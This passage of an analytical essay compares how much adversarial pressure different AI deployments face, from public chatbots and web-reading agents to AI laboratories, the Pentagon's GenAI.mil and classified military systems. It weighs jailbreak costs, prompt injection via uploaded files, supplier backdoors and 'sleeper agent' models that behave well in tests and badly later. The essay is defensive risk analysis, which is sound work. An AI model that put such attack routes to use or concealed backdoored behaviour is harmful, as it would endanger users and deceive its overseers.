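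Attackers could also go through a supplier. Three companies now provide models, so a backdoor in one would leave users of the other two unaffected, but an attacker also has three companies to try. Google serves the military from its commercial cloud and separates government customers with software rather than by housing them in different buildings. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) quotes a Google executive who presents this as an advantage because it lets the company get new models approved faster. The separation therefore depends on that software having no serious flaw.

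Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil eight weeks after it reached Google's commercial customers. The delay gives the public time to find weaknesses before the military relies on the model, but it also lets foreign agencies practise on a similar model for the price of an ordinary account. FAR.AI later used random attacks to find universal jailbreaks for the public version at an average cost of $278 each. The military version may have different filters, so jailbreaking it may cost a different amount.

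Some staff are at least suspicious by habit. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that when the invitation to GenAI.mil popped up on their screens, a senior army official and colleagues wondered whether somebody was hacking them. Such suspicion is useful against fraudulent emails but helps less against an instruction hidden in a file, because the person who uploads the file sees nothing odd.

### What the military has published about its own tests

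The Pentagon has published very little that can be compared with the tests of public models. Its best known exercise concerned military medicine. In January 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office announced the results of a crowdsourced test run with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Many such findings would be mistakes that a model makes when nobody is attacking it. Without the number of attempts, we also can't calculate an attack success rate.

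DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which aims to build a red team for AI used in combat. It is more relevant here than the medical exercise because its testers are supposed to attack systems as an enemy would. For the same reason, its most interesting results are likely to stay secret.

Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was approved for GenAI.mil. An anonymous official told Breaking Defense that the Impact Level 5 authorisation proves the agents meet "rigorous security controls". That authorisation is mainly about whether a system is fit to store sensitive data, and it doesn't measure how often a hidden instruction would make an agent misbehave. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*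 (2026) promises that both the model and the platform will have safeguards and that military data will stay in the government's environment, but it contains no test results.

### Classified networks

Much less is public about AI on classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Impact Level 6, one of the two environments involved, holds information up to the secret level. Mazol said in September that the most advanced models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions.

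Some military systems that help commanders make decisions already have many users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports on the best known, which combines intelligence and sensor data. But the number of users doesn't show how often a system is attacked, and even basic facts about the Department of Defense's new AI contracts are missing. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) raises the problem of how little the department tells Congress and the public about how it uses the tools.

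These networks are certainly harder to reach. Michael said that secret work runs in specialised clouds with no connection to other systems.

A failure in combat could have much worse consequences than one on GenAI.mil. The US military reportedly used AI extensively in its 2026 war with Iran. According to Michael, people still draw up the target lists, but AI can help choose when to strike by combining the weather with the positions of American and allied forces, partly to avoid hitting friendly troops. If an enemy falsified those positions, the system might recommend a strike while those troops were near the target.

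### Weapons and sensors

Weapons and sensors face a different kind of pressure. An enemy jams a drone's radio link or satellite navigation, hides vehicles under nets, or puts out decoys that look like tanks to a camera. These attacks can't sensibly be counted in prompts, because an hour of jamming might be one attempt against one drone or thousands of attempts against everything that flies past. Armies would jam a drone steered by a human pilot just as readily, so much of this pressure isn't aimed at AI. AI may even be a response to jamming, because a drone that recognises its target by itself doesn't need a radio link at the end of its flight.

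### Weighing one attack against another

Counting attempts treats a pasted prompt and a year of espionage as equals. Security engineers have two established ways of doing better.

The first comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators give an attack points for the time it takes and for the expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. The sum is the *attack potential*, which is basic up to 9 points and "beyond high" from 25. The table applies the points from version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation method to three attacks. The choice of categories is a matter of judgement.

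| Factor | Pasting a public jailbreak | An expert's new universal jailbreak | A backdoor in a custom military model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day: 0 | Up to a week: 1 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
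| Total | 0 | 7 | 48 |

Nearly every jailbreak in the published research is basic on this scale, including the universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's older classifiers, which took 27 hours each. The scale was evidently made for attacks that need months and a laboratory, so it can't distinguish a beginner from a professional jailbreaker, though it does distinguish both from someone who corrupts a military model. The points aren't proportional to effort (48 doesn't mean seven times as hard as 7), and they don't account for how many people try.

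Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed the other scale in a 2024 report for RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*. They sort attackers by the resources behind a single operation:

| Level | Attacker | Rough effort | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
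| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking services | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

For example, a company reaches security level 3 if it can probably stop attackers up to level 3 from stealing its model weights. The scale is better than the Common Criteria for comparing deployments because people and years can be added up.

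### How well protected are the laboratories?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

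Accounts of the report differ slightly. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3 rather than "at or just below" it. The difference matters because a company below level 3 might also lose its weights to a well-organised criminal gang. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the level describes the companies, not their models. A company with a poor rating could therefore still have excellent refusals and filters.

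The rating rests on anonymous sources, but it fits others' earlier estimates. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai put the leading companies at roughly level 3. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and warned that level 5, which is needed against the most capable states, could take five years of research and a huge investment.

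A security level describes which attackers would probably get in, but not how many are trying. A shop with a weak lock may never attract a burglar. Newspaper headlines about "highly vulnerable" laboratories tend to conflate vulnerability with the number of attacks.

There are good reasons to expect states to try to steal models, though. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that China has strong incentives to steal American companies' internal models, and cites a CrowdStrike estimate that China-related hacking rose by 150% in 2024. That figure covers hacking across the economy, so it shows the ability and willingness to hack but doesn't measure attacks on AI laboratories. There is little public evidence of actual attempts. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, but in 2025 Google saw no direct state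 attacks on frontier models by the groups it tracks.

### What is measured, estimated and unknown

| Deployment | Number of attempts | Skill of the attackers | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots | Estimated: 1 to 40 million a day on ChatGPT | Partly measured: mostly crude, with some state groups and criminals | An account |
| Civilian agents that read the web | Unknown in real use, measured in contests | Unknown, though criminals have had some success | A web page, email or file |
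| AI laboratories | Unknown | Estimated: states have the ability and the motive | A break-in, an insider or a supplier |
| GenAI.mil | Traffic measured, attacks unknown | Unknown | An identity card, or a file, web page or supplier |
| Decision support on classified networks | Unknown | Unknown, but crude attackers can hardly reach it | An insider, a supplier or corrupted intelligence |
| Weapons and sensors | Not countable as prompts | Armies with specialised units | To be within range of a sensor or radio |

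Estimates of how often people attack a deployment exist only for public chatbots. Any ranking of all six deployments must therefore rely on guesses, and it should state them and check which ones change the ranking.

### How the ranking flips

Effort can be measured in person-years (2,000 hours, or one person's full-time work for a year). Suppose ChatGPT receives eight million jailbreak attempts a day and each takes a minute. That comes to about 49 million hours a year, or 24,000 person-years. On RAND's scale, an ordinary operation by a leading state service takes about 100 person-years, and a top-priority one takes about 1,000 for each year it runs. Idle and curious people would therefore spend as much time jailbreaking one chatbot in a year as 240 ordinary state operations take.

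An hour of somebody's lunch break isn't worth an hour of a professional's work, however. Let C be the person-years that casual attackers spend on a deployment, P the person-years that professionals spend, and k the number of casual hours that count the same as one professional hour. Let S be the stakes, meaning how bad a failure is compared with a failure of a public chatbot. Then

score = S × (C + kP)

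These figures for professional effort are guesses. Laboratories face ten ordinary state operations and one top-priority operation, totaling 2,000 person-years. Classified decision support faces five ordinary operations, totaling 500 person-years, and GenAI.mil faces two, totaling 200. Criminals and states together spend 500 person-years attacking civilian agents and 100 getting past the safeguards of public chatbots, where simple lies often work. Weapons are left for later because a guess about them would be even looser. In the table, each state operation counts as one attempt, and k is 20.

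| Deployment | Stakes (S) | Attempts a year | Hours alone (k = 1, S = 1) | Weighted for skill (k = 20, S = 1) | Weighted for skill and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots | 1 | 2.9 billion | 24,400 | 26,300 | 26,300 |
| Civilian agents | 2 | 1 million (a guess) | 510 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| AI laboratories | 10 | 11 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| GenAI.mil | 5 | 300,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
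| Classified decision support | 20 | 5 | 500 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Public chatbots face the most adversarial pressure by a huge margin if we count attempts, and by a factor of twelve if we count hours. If we count each professional hour as twenty casual ones, the laboratories overtake them. If we also weight by stakes, classified decision support moves into second place and public chatbots fall to third.

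The laboratories face more adversarial pressure than public chatbots once k reaches about 13. That threshold varies widely with the number of jailbreak attempts, from less than 2 at one million a day to 64 at forty million. It depends just as much on the guess about states. If laboratories faced only one ordinary state operation a year, they would receive the same professional effort as the chatbots, and no value of k alone would put them ahead.

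The last column also includes stakes, while adversarial pressure is only the effort opponents put into attacking a system. A military system can be important without many people attacking it. Opponents do work harder on targets that matter, but the guesses for P are already supposed to include that. The previous column measures pressure alone.

### The case for public chatbots

The only part of the ranking with direct evidence is the public's jailbreak attempts, which number in the millions a day. The eleven state operations against laboratories are an assumption. Public chatbots also face skilled attacks from paid testers, criminals who sell jailbreaks, and state groups that want help with hacking. No military language model is known to have failed on the scale of Grok, a public chatbot that generated millions of sexualised images.

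This case is weakest in counting every attempt as a minute of effort, because many attempts consist of pasting texts that developers already know. Copies that still work do add something. But if nine in ten attempts are copies that add nothing, C falls to about 2,400 person-years, and the laboratories come first once a professional hour counts for slightly more than a casual hour.

### The case for AI laboratories

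A state group that stole a model's weights would no longer need to lie or open replacement accounts. A foreign intelligence service can gain more from this single break-in than from one at any other target. AI laboratories also hold research secrets and unreleased models, which are worth stealing even for a government with no interest in chatbots.

Attackers could also reach the other deployments through a laboratory. The Cipher Brief cites research on "sleeper agent" models, which behave well in tests and badly later, and warns that China could use such techniques against AI intended for American infrastructure or defence. OpenAI, one of the two companies the reviews rated at or just below level 3, supplies both GenAI.mil and the classified networks. Someone who tampered with its models before delivery could bypass the identity cards and the disconnected clouds.

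If states mainly attack AI laboratories, their attacks are hard to classify as civilian or military. The target is a private company with mostly civilian customers, but the attacker may be targeting its military customers.

This argument would be stronger if it had more incidents behind it, although thefts by careful spies might never become public.

### The case for civilian agents

Civilian agents do badly in the table mostly because nobody knows how often people attack them. An attacker needs only a web page or an email, and can use the same one against every agent that reads it. Criminals can also make money directly if the agent has access to someone's accounts or passwords, and one has already used hidden instructions to steal an AI vendor's keys.

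If criminals spent 2,000 person-years on such attacks instead of 500, civilian agents would tie with the laboratories in the skill-weighted column. That would take only 1,500 more people working full time worldwide, so the figure for civilian agents could rise quickly as they become more common.

### The case for military systems

A military system has opponents whose job is to make it fail, and in wartime they have to keep trying when a teenager who couldn't jailbreak a chatbot would lose interest. Iran, for example, had strong reason to interfere with American decision-support systems during the 2026 war, whether or not it had the means.

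In the table, classified decision support overtakes the laboratories only if its S is more than 40, four times the laboratories' value. Someone concerned mainly about a mistaken strike on allied troops might well choose a value that high, while someone who thinks a stolen model could help terrorists make a biological weapon would give the laboratories the higher value. This disagreement can't be settled with the numbers because it is about which disaster is worse.

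The military could face more adversarial pressure because of the AI in its weapons. If weapons have the same stakes as classified decision support, 20, and the same k, they would match the laboratories' 400,000 if 1,000 people worked full time on deceiving or disabling their AI. Large armies have far more people than that in electronic warfare and camouflage, but nobody outside those armies knows how many of them work against AI in particular. It may also be unclear whether an ordinary jamming crew should count.

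GenAI.mil is a much weaker candidate. If attacks aren't weighted by their stakes, it would have to face about thirteen ordinary state operations a year, rather than the two assumed here, to match the pressure on public chatbots. Its content is unclassified, and a foreign agency that can steal military emails directly may see no need to trick the assistant that summarises them. That could change as staff give their agents more to do.

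Civilian deployments almost certainly face more attempted attacks than the chatbots that soldiers and officials use, and probably more skilled effort too. If military deployments also include weapons in wartime, they may well face more pressure than civilian ones, but most of that pressure has little to do with language models.
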